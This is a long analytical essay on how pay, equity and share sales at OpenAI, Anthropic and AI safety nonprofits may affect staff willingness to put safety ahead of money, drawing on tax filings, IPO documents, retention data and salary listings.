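In February 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, asked Musk for advice about Andrew Tulloch, an engineer who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. OpenAI's standard offer was $175,000 plus a target bonus of $125,000, a cut of more than 60%. Tulloch was close to accepting the offer but worried about the money. Brockman wondered whether to hire him only if he was excited enough to accept the cut, which is the selection argument for a compensation limit. Musk told him to offer more, because OpenAI would lose to DeepMind without the best people. Brockman agreed. Tulloch stayed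 at Facebook and did not join OpenAI until 2023.

### Pay in the 2016 tax filing

American nonprofits have to disclose what they pay their best-paid people. These are the largest salaries and bonuses in OpenAI's 2016 tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, a site that publishes nonprofits' filings.

| | Salary | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever, research director | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow, researcher (from March) | $208,243 | $600,000 |
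| Pieter Abbeel, researcher (from June) | $175,000 | $250,000 |
| Vicki Cheung, engineer | $297,917 | none |
| John Schulman, researcher | $275,000 | none |
| Greg Brockman, chief technology officer | $175,000 | none |
| Diederik Kingma, researcher | $172,917 | none |

OpenAI had neither a pay cap nor a narrow pay range. Sutskever earned more than ten times as much as Brockman, a wider gap than the pay rules at Ben & Jerry's or Mondragon ever allowed. Nonprofit status limited pay only by preventing OpenAI from offering shares and making it rely on donors for cash.

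In *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018), Sutskever said he had turned down offers several times larger than his OpenAI pay, and others had done the same. Schulman, Brockman and Kingma earned less than the $300,000 to $500,000 that Metz reported big technology companies paid specialists with little or no experience. Goodfellow, however, took no obvious pay cut. Google had been paying him $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, and his OpenAI bonus was also $600,000. He went back to Google after 11 months.

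Abbeel and two colleagues left OpenAI in 2017 to start a robotics company, and another founding researcher, Andrej Karpathy, went to run AI at Tesla. All of them joined or started companies that could give them shares. But Karpathy was also taking a much bigger job, and Abbeel's group had a business idea. OpenAI had a staff of 52 in 2016, and a handful of departures is too few to show that nonprofit pay was failing.

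### Why OpenAI added equity

The shortage of money for computing is much better documented. Musk gave the nonprofit just under $45 million and other donors gave a little over $90 million, Fortune (2024) reported from OpenAI's published account. In 2016 the nonprofit spent $7.1 million on staff and $2.3 million on cloud computing. The donations, about $135 million in total, would have paid for that year's staff 19 times over, but not for the computing the founders expected to need. OpenAI later said that in 2019 it had estimated it would need about $10 billion in capital.

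The founders also disagreed about who should be in charge. Court files quoted by Tom's Hardware include notes in which Brockman called the move to a for-profit the only chance to get free of Musk. In a 2026 rebuttal, OpenAI said that Musk was misrepresenting the record and that the founders had worried in 2017 that donations could not pay for the work. Neither account suggests that unhappiness over salaries was the main reason for the change.

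In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing and for "attracting and retaining talented people", and that the new structure would let it offer staff equity, as start-ups do. Employees received profit participation units, which are rights to a share of future profits. Equity also let the company promise researchers a large reward without spending money it needed for computers.

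### A cap on returns is not a cap on pay

OpenAI called the new company "capped-profit" because it capped what each investor or employee could eventually receive from a stake. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, so, as TechCrunch pointed out, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after a return of $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated caps separately with each partner and did not publish the caps for staff.

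This arrangement did not limit salaries or the number of units OpenAI could grant. It also did little to reduce what employees would lose from a safety delay. Suppose an employee receives units worth $1 million, capped at 100 times that value, and they rise to $5 million. A delay that cuts their value by a tenth costs the employee $500,000, with or without the cap. The cap starts to weaken the incentive to avoid a delay only when the units approach $100 million.

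Other parts of the 2019 design dealt with conflicts of interest more directly. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their financial stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes, and only directors without stakes could vote when the interests of investors or staff conflicted with the mission.

The cap on investors' returns did not last long enough to have much effect. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its $300 billion valuation in early 2025 put the first investors near their limit. This ignores dilution from later share issues. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI said that investors wanted conventional equity (Fortune, 2024). Ben & Jerry's had also dropped its pay ratio when it became an obstacle.

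### The letter of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Four directors, including Sutskever, made the decision. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and Brockman, who had resigned in protest. By the following Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

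OpenAI was arranging a tender offer, a sale in which outside investors buy units from employees, at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times that of a sale earlier that year. An employee whose units were worth $300,000 in the spring could expect about $900,000. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, so employees who wanted to protect that money had a reason to sign.

But employees also had other reasons to sign the letter. The board gave them almost no explanation for dismissing a popular chief executive. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. An employee who believed that OpenAI's survival was good for the world could reasonably disagree. Signing was also easy because colleagues could see who had signed and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match everyone's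 pay.

The size of the majority is weak evidence against a purely financial explanation. About nine in ten employees signed, although long-serving staff had far more to sell than people who had joined that year. If money had been the main motive, newcomers should have been noticeably less willing to sign. However, newcomers also held unvested units, and nobody has published a comparison of who signed with what they owned.

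A compensation limit might not have protected the board's decision. Staff would have had less to lose from a cancelled share sale, but if OpenAI had paid well below the market rate, Microsoft could have offered everyone a raise as well as a job, which would have strengthened their threat to leave. The 2019 rules kept conflicted directors from voting, but they did not give the board a way to keep the lab running if its staff left.

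Altman's case complicates the idea that equity pushes leaders towards commerce. He led OpenAI through its most commercial period, though he had said he held no equity in it and the nonprofit's filing for 2023 put his pay at $76,001 (Fortune, 2024). A chief executive can want growth for influence, or because he thinks it serves the mission, and low pay changes neither motive. In 2024 the company discussed giving him a stake.

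### Exit agreements and vested equity

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing units that had already vested. Under the exit paperwork, employees had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their units. The paperwork also let the company decide who could take part in future share sales, and units that could not be sold were worth little in practice.

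Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by a clause he had not known about. *Vox* then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign the exit agreement, even though he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, or 85% of his family's wealth. He later kept the equity, but his refusal is unusually clear evidence of mission motivation because he accepted the loss before OpenAI changed its policy.

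Most people who left OpenAI had signed the agreement. Some may have had nothing critical to say, or may have treated it as routine paperwork. Others may have signed because of the money, but they could not say so without breaking the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how many there were. Former employees' silence before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were content.

Vested shares free employees to leave on principle only if the company cannot take them back or block their sale. Until 2024, OpenAI claimed the power to do both. Lower salaries would not have solved this problem. Smaller equity grants would have left employees with less to lose, but a contract guaranteeing their right to keep and sell vested shares would have removed the threat without cutting pay.

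### The safety staff who left

Some of OpenAI's safety researchers left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, and a larger number left in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the number of staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

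One explanation is that equity had changed the company around them. OpenAI hired hundreds of people after 2019, and these new employees gained more from a successful product than from a cautious decision. This fits the model Ghatak described, in which commitment dies out if the share of motivated staff falls too low. Equity also made leaving easier, since employees who had sold units in a tender offer could live without a salary.

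Leike's complaint, though, was about computing power and priorities. A lab with modest salaries could also have neglected its safety team, because it would have faced equally strong competition from Google for customers. Kokotajlo's estimate includes people who left for ordinary reasons, and he did not compare it with turnover among other staff.

Leaving OpenAI was not always a financial sacrifice. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, whose shares later rose enormously, and Sutskever started a company that investors soon valued in the billions. Unvested equity did not keep them at OpenAI, which is reassuring for anyone who fears that money traps people. But OpenAI lost staff who cared about safety and kept others who were more comfortable with its direction, and a limit on pay would not have prevented that.

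In October 2026 another OpenAI safety lead resigned, calling the company's culture broken and saying that AI companies were nowhere near cautious enough, according to iFeng (2026), a Chinese news site summarizing a *Guardian* report.

### Ordinary shares and very high pay

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed the restructuring that ended the cap. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, which must by law consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and took ordinary equity, so its stake rises in proportion with everyone else's. The month before, Taylor had said in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the stake would exceed $100 billion. That gives the foundation a very large sum for charity, but if a safety delay lowers the company's value, the foundation that controls it now loses part of every dollar,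 much as the staff do.

Musk had sued over the move away from the original nonprofit, seeking $150 billion. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict removed a legal threat to the new structure, but it did not decide whether that structure had made OpenAI less faithful to its mission. Four weeks later, a judge dismissed a separate trade secret suit that Musk's company xAI had brought against OpenAI (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

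OpenAI's London subsidiary employed 110 people on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, according to company accounts reported by Ingham (2026) in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. That is about £2.3 million each, or roughly $3 million, which is more than OpenAI paid Sutskever in 2016. Share awards made up £168 million of the £258 million, and wages and salaries made up £87.3 million. The 2024 average was £1.1 million per employee, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* (2026), which credits the *Guardian*.

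Pay varies widely around the average, because the office employs sales and government relations staff as well as researchers, who get the highest pay. The share figure is an accounting cost, not cash paid to employees. Still, a limit on salaries alone would have left nearly two thirds of the cost untouched. Visa filings from late 2025 list base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for OpenAI's researchers, before any equity, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site citing Business Insider.

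Employees have been able to turn much of this equity into cash. OpenAI completed at least eight share sales in five years, which paid them more than $9 billion, according to reporting by *The Information* cited in *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). In June 2026 the company was planning another sale at a valuation of $730 billion.

That month OpenAI also filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but in September Altman said it would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. If he meant it, OpenAI delayed a large payday for its shareholders on safety grounds. Ingham notes that critics suspect worries about OpenAI's finances also played a part. The private sales make the delay easier for staff to accept, so it is not a strong test of whether they would give up money for safety.

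### Highly paid researchers who challenge executives

In 2026, several of OpenAI's best-paid researchers have been among its loudest critics, which would not be expected if valuable shares made people unwilling to slow their company down. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of researchers, some of them among the best-paid scientists in the world, who argue with executives in public and have clashed repeatedly with company strategy.

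They seem to have had some success. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, abandoned a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that campaigns for the AI industry, after some researchers openly criticized it. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a California bill requiring independent audits.

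OpenAI says its policies follow from what it sees its technology doing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted to a political backlash and now expected some regulation whatever they did. If either explanation is right, OpenAI might have backed the same bills without pressure from researchers.

The researchers' influence probably comes from their scarcity, which also explains their pay. Executives listen to people who could leave for a competitor tomorrow, and a competitor's offer of $100 million makes leaving a believable threat. Past share sales may help too, because someone with several million dollars in the bank can risk being fired. The thousands of less sought-after employees lack both advantages. They have more to lose from arguing with their managers, and their views get less attention.

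On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Curi interpreted the firings as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent. The public evidence does not settle whether Curi's account or the company's is right.

A pay limit at OpenAI alone would not make these researchers less scarce. It might strengthen their threats to leave, since the gap between their pay and a competitor's offer would grow. But more of them might actually leave, and OpenAI would then have fewer employees whom its executives could not ignore.

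## How Anthropic combines fixed pay levels with large equity stakes

When DeepMind tried to outbid OpenAI for its founding team in December 2015, OpenAI raised the team's salaries the next day. Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, refused to match the far larger offers Meta made to its staff in 2025. Anthropic's pay was already high, and when the company went public in November 2026, nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper. Anthropic limits the differences in pay between colleagues but not the total, so its record is evidence about pay compression but provides little evidence about a pay cap.

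### Fixed levels and equal founders

Anthropic's level-based pay starts with a take-it-or-leave-it job offer, according to *Scoop*, an Axios article about the company's job interviews (Mills, 2026).

Under such a rule, matching even one outside offer is expensive. Suppose 100 engineers on the same level each earn $1 million a year, and a competitor offers one of them $20 million. Matching the offer for that engineer alone would cost an extra $19 million a year and break the rule. Matching it for the whole level would cost an extra $1.9 billion a year. The company therefore has a strong reason to refuse, and staff gain nothing by bargaining with outside offers.

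Anthropic treats its founders in the same way. "Each co-founder is paid equal compensation," the company wrote in the registration statement required before it could sell shares to the public. Gerut (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that each of the seven owns between 231 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% to 1.5% of the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, each received a salary of $654,167 in 2025 and now each receive $1.4 million. A pay consultant told Gerut that paying all the founders the same was unusual, and that such arrangements usually change as pay becomes more closely tied to people's positions.

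Anthropic looks almost as egalitarian as Mondragon on salaries alone. The chief executive's salary is about four times the $320,000 to $405,000 that Fore found the company offering staff software engineers, though they are far from its lowest-paid employees. Equity makes the gap much wider. At the price Anthropic set for its shares in November, each founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion, roughly 450 times the average employee's stake.

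### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta was hiring for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. According to OODA Loop, a technology news site, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Some were worth more than $100 million.

*AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) summarizes the reasons Amodei gave on a podcast for not matching Meta's offers. He said that if Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dart board" and hits your name, you don't deserve ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague. He also said that Meta was trying to buy alignment with the mission, and that nobody can buy it.

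At least two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, reportedly left Anthropic for Meta. Amodei said that several others had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". The share who accepted is unknown because nobody has published how many Anthropic employees received offers. Sam Altman said at the time that none of OpenAI's best people had gone to Meta. Executives have an interest in making these claims, and it is easy to decide after people leave that they were not among the best.

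Refusing Meta also turned out to cost employees less than it seemed. Much of their equity was in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and Cameron reports that the average price was $2.91. An employee with a million options had gained about $80 million by the time Anthropic sold shares at $83, so turning down $100 million from Meta cost that employee little. Nobody could be sure of this gain in 2025, but anyone who expected Anthropic to grow had a financial reason to stay. In the joining rule, the equity's expected growth is part of *p*, the pay, so the decision to stay is weaker evidence of *m*, the motivation.

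### Retention across the labs

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. It counted how many employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later. Fortune (2026) published newer figures from Zeki, which compares how many research and advanced engineering staff join each lab with how many leave.

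| | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire published its figures in May 2025, before the dispute, so they can't show whether Anthropic lost people by refusing to match Meta. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is also too small to credit to a pay policy. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) adds that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is difficult to assess because both companies were young and had fairly small staffs.

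Zeki's ratio covers the year of Meta's offers, but it rises when a lab hires more people as well as when fewer leave. Two labs with 1,000 researchers each might both lose 50 in a year. If one hires 1,100 people and the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 and 2, although their researchers are equally likely to leave. Anthropic was growing very fast in 2025, but its ratio is still hard to reconcile with the prediction that a lab that won't bid for individuals must lose its researchers to labs that will.

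People moving between labs mostly chose Anthropic too. Fortune (2025), citing SignalFire's data, reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to one. SignalFire's researchers thought some of this was unsurprising, since Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff who were ready to move. The engineers may have wanted to work on safety, on the best models, or at a company whose shares were about to rise, and the data do not distinguish between these reasons.

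### How equal grants became unequal fortunes

None of this caps compensation. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the company's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year.

Equity makes pay less equal between colleagues. Suppose two engineers on the same level each receive $1 million in shares when they join, one when a share is worth $3 and the other when it is worth $30. The first gets about 333,000 shares and the second about 33,000. At $83 a share, the first engineer has about $28 million and the second about $2.8 million for the same job. Any company whose shares rise quickly will produce similar gaps between people who joined at different times.

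Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held $232 billion at that price, or about $44 million each. Figures in the company's filings give a similar total of $235 billion. Staff held about 1.8 billion options, each worth $83 minus the $2.91 exercise price, or $144 billion in all. They also held other awards covering 1.1 billion shares, worth $91 billion.

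The typical employee holds much less than the average. According to estimates that Cameron cites, up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, and about 600 had more than $100 million. Since 2,800 is just over half of the 5,300 employees, the median was probably near $10 million, roughly a quarter of the average. The richest 600 together held at least $60 billion, more than a quarter of the total.

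The value of these stakes changes quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at $87.64 on November 23 and at around $105 a week later. The average employee's awards cover about 547,000 shares, so they gained more than $9 million in value that week. In the earlier example of a safety delay that cut the share price by a tenth, the average employee lost a little over $4 million. Ordinary market swings can be larger than that, which may make the cost of a delay harder to notice without reducing it.

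### When staff may sell

Companies that list their shares usually stop insiders from selling for some months, so that heavy selling doesn't push the price down. The schedule below combines the rules described by Fore, Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Date | Shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 10% of the stock of staff other than the founders, 315 million shares including those of directors and former staff |
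| December 15 to February 2 | 1.3 billion shares, in four batches |
| After the results for 2026 | Another 1.7 billion shares, including 35% of the stock of staff other than the founders |
| Mid-May 2027, or sooner after first-quarter results | Most remaining shares, and some of the founders' |
| November 2027, or sooner after third-quarter results | The rest of the founders' shares |

An average employee who sold the full 10% at $83 would have received about $4.4 million before tax, and one with the median stake about $1 million, provided enough of their stock had vested. With that much money, they could probably afford to resign over a matter of principle. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Until then, they can do little to protect themselves from a fall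 in the share price, so the financial pressure against a safety delay is probably strongest in the first months after the listing.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board and have no financial interest in the company. A separate share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, and staff vote only on a limited set of questions. The trust addresses part of the mission integrity problem, because the trustees lose no money when the share price falls. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company it controls. However, executives whose stakes are worth about $20 billion each still run Anthropic from day to day, and they know more than the trustees about how worrying a test result is.

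### Giving the money away

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a share worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its filing, Anthropic called these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

Founders who keep the pledge would still have an interest in the share price, as would staff who plan to donate. If a founder holds $20 billion in shares and the price falls by a tenth, the holding loses $2 billion. Under the pledge, charities bear $1.6 billion of that loss and the founder bears $400 million.

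Staff can also pledge shares to charity. Anthropic adds one share for each share that newer employees pledge and three for each that longer-serving employees pledge, as Canelakes reports from the company's plan documents. If a longer-serving employee pledges $1 million in shares, charities eventually receive $4 million. In Hansmann's theory, workers at a company hesitate to accept lower pay because the savings go to its shareholders. Anthropic's shareholders instead bear the cost of the match. Weinberg examines this cost in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

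About half of the staff take part in the donation matching. Their pledges were worth about $23 billion at $95 a share, less than a tenth of the value of staff holdings at that price. That is generous by most standards, and the matching probably makes Anthropic more attractive to people who want to give. The pledges are weaker evidence of commitment to AI safety, since staff can support global health or animal welfare instead.

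The company has also put 5% of its shares into its Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The money available for good causes, from both employees and the company, therefore grows with the company's value.

### Newer hires and the culture interview

Amodei seems to doubt that pay attracts the right people. A source told Mills that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. This is secondhand, but it fits with the interview question about the stock falling to zero. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. Two former employees told Mills that the stock question was added later, and posts on an anonymous forum suggest that interviewers were using it by 2025.

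The candidate who admitted on that forum that worthless stock would make them unhappy added, "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer". Others can practice a better answer. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, which makes sense for a job that can raise their salary by $200,000. A question that everybody knows in advance mainly screens out people who are honest or unprepared.

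If Ghatak is right that motivation dies out when committed staff become too small a share of the workforce, growth makes the problem worse. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists, but the company now employs more than 5,000 people. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five anonymous sources are too few to describe a company of this size, and former employees may be less content than those who stayed.

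Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that losing its culture as it grows could harm the business, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). Lawyers list even remote risks in such filings, so this is weak evidence that the culture is weakening. The article also reports that the junior-level share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025. Experienced people usually have better offers elsewhere, so Anthropic probably has few employees like candidate D in the earlier table, who joins because nobody else would pay as much.

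### A resignation two months before vesting

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the reaction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog. Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

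Coxon gave up money to leave Anthropic after four months, because its staff must stay for six months before any of their stock vests (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). His first shares would have vested in early November, about two weeks before the listing. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. Daniel Kokotajlo had made the same kind of sacrifice at OpenAI, although the equity he stood to lose had already vested.

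Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, which he also criticized. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that it would in the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was sincere, but not firsthand evidence that Anthropic broke a commitment.

His case also shows that Anthropic's pay did not keep out someone who cared a great deal about safety. A lower salary might have attracted more people like him, but he left because of the company's direction, and a compensation limit would not have changed that. His colleagues' replies are harder to interpret, because people who share his fears and stay may believe they can make the technology safer from inside, or they may be reluctant to give up their shares. Many probably have both motives and could not say how much each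 matters.

### Whether Anthropic is the more careful lab

The displacement argument against a compensation limit assumes that people who leave Anthropic go somewhere less careful. Some researchers deny this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction, and Coxon spoke to them. A month earlier, New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, had asked Anthropic to pause the listing until it dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development.

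An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. When Amodei rang the opening bell, he said that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

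Anthropic can also point to its refusal to give the American military unrestricted use of its technology, which lost it government contracts, and to its limits on access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks and cyberdefense. Amodei says Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. But Mills points out that these choices may not have cost money overall. After the dispute with the military, Anthropic's Claude app became the most downloaded in American app stores.

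Part of the disagreement is about what it means to be careful. Anthropic could test each model more thoroughly than its competitors and still make the world more dangerous by speeding up the race, and Coxon and the protesters mostly object to the race itself. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Whether a low pay limit would help depends on what competitors would do if Anthropic slowed down. If they would slow down too, critics have good reason to want Anthropic's best researchers to leave the industry, and a limit that drove them out might help. If they would take the lead instead, the limit would do harm.

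### Hiring as pressure on competitors

Amodei also claims that Anthropic's hiring makes other labs more careful. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that Amodei asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. After several such messages, he says, the other company gets tired of losing people and sets up a team to do the same thing. If he is right, displacement can work in a careful lab's favor, because the people it attracts put pressure on the labs that lost them.

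So far, the evidence is Amodei's own account. Anyone could test the claim by listing when Anthropic adopted each of its safety practices, then checking whether competitors followed and whether their staff had asked for the change. Competitors might also have copied a practice because of regulators, customers or published research.

Anthropic's hiring can push other labs to adopt its safety practices only if it recruits people those labs want, and a very low pay limit would reduce their number. But a candidate who accepts less money because of a safety practice gives the other company better evidence that the practice matters. If Anthropic also offered the most money, that company could reasonably conclude that it needed to raise its pay rather than change its safety practices. Anthropic's policy of paying well without matching extreme offers may therefore work better for this purpose than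 either a low cap or a bidding war.

### How to tell whether wealth changes decisions

Nobody has yet shown that equity makes Anthropic's staff less willing to slow down. The company's pay system would make this unusually easy to study, since two people at the same level can differ greatly in wealth only because the share price rose between their start dates. Anthropic could compare people hired just before and just after a jump in its valuation to see which group more often reported safety problems, objected to a release or signed public letters about AI risk. If the richer group did these things less often, wealth would be a likely cause. Comparing the earliest employees with the newest would be misleading, because the early ones were also more likely to come from the safety community.

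The listing has created another test of Anthropic's commitment to its principles. Mills noted in August that it was hard to tell whether the company's principled decisions had cost it anything, because it was still private. Investors now price its shares every trading day. If Anthropic announced a delay for safety reasons and its shares fell by 10%, everyone could see what the decision had cost and whether the company kept to it. The share price would be weaker evidence if investors had already expected the delay or if it coincided with bad sales.

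Departures will take longer to interpret. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the day of the listing, but by early December it was far too soon to know, because most staff shares were still locked up. The first useful evidence should come after the spring of 2027, and it will need to be compared with normal turnover. If 80% of staff stay for at least two years, as in SignalFire's data, roughly 10% leave in an ordinary year, which would be more than 500 people at Anthropic's present size. Even a larger number would be hard to interpret, because some of the newly rich will retire or start companies, and others may leave to fund safety research with the money they made.

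## AI safety nonprofits and government AI institutes

Unlike Anthropic, the nonprofits and government agencies that study the dangers of AI have no shares to offer. They already work under a compensation limit, and they recruit from the same pool of researchers as the labs.

### What safety nonprofits pay

METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could do serious harm by acting on their own, listed technical jobs at about $286,000 to $503,000 a year and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* lists a higher range for staff who will spend up to several weeks at a time inside AI labs investigating incidents. Redwood Research, which studies how AI systems might turn against the people running them, offers researchers up to $850,000, according to the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (*Redwood Research*).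 The table also includes two other nonprofits, Transluce (*Research Scientist/Research Engineer*) and FAR.AI (*Research Lead*).

The closest equivalents at a lab are two jobs at Anthropic. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* involves making AI systems do what people intend, and the other job involves testing what Anthropic's models can do on their own.

| Employer and job | Advertised salary | Shares as well |
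|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research lead | $170,000–$270,000 | no |
| Transluce, researcher | $250,000–$500,000 | no |
| METR, technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | no |
| METR, investigator inside labs | $402,048–$578,583 | no |
| Redwood, researcher | $350,000–$850,000 | no |
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $350,000–$500,000 | yes |
| Anthropic, tester of autonomous abilities | $320,000–$850,000 | yes |

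METR calls its base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" in *Careers*, and the table supports this. Few of these jobs require a financial sacrifice by ordinary standards. JobsRadar's *Research Scientist salaries* puts the median advertised salary for research scientists of all kinds at $200,000, based on 490 listings. Only FAR.AI's range is close to that.

Matching the labs' salaries gets more expensive every year. Anthropic once advertised its alignment research job at $315,000 to $340,000, well below the present range. METR offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000 in 2024. A nonprofit that ties its salaries to the labs' has to find more donations whenever the labs raise pay.

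The main limit is the lack of equity. At OpenAI's London office, shares made up 65% of staff costs in 2025, so an employer that matched the salaries but gave no shares would pay about a third as much in total. That is a much larger pay cut than the roughly 10% that well-paid nonprofit staff accepted in Florida. Some researchers evidently accept it, perhaps because $500,000 a year covers everything they want to buy. But 80,000 Hours lists Redwood as having no more than ten employees, which is little evidence about whether a lab could find 5,000 people willing to give up shares.

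The pay of METR's investigators does not depend on any lab's share price, so a worrying report about the lab they are investigating cannot reduce it. It is also high enough that taking the job doesn't require unusual self-sacrifice. They may still hope to work for the lab one day, which could make them reluctant to offend it.

### The British exemption

Government institutes pay much less than the nonprofits. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most advanced models, often before their release. Its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed in September 2026, listed five pay levels for people who attack the labs' safeguards to find weaknesses.

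| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
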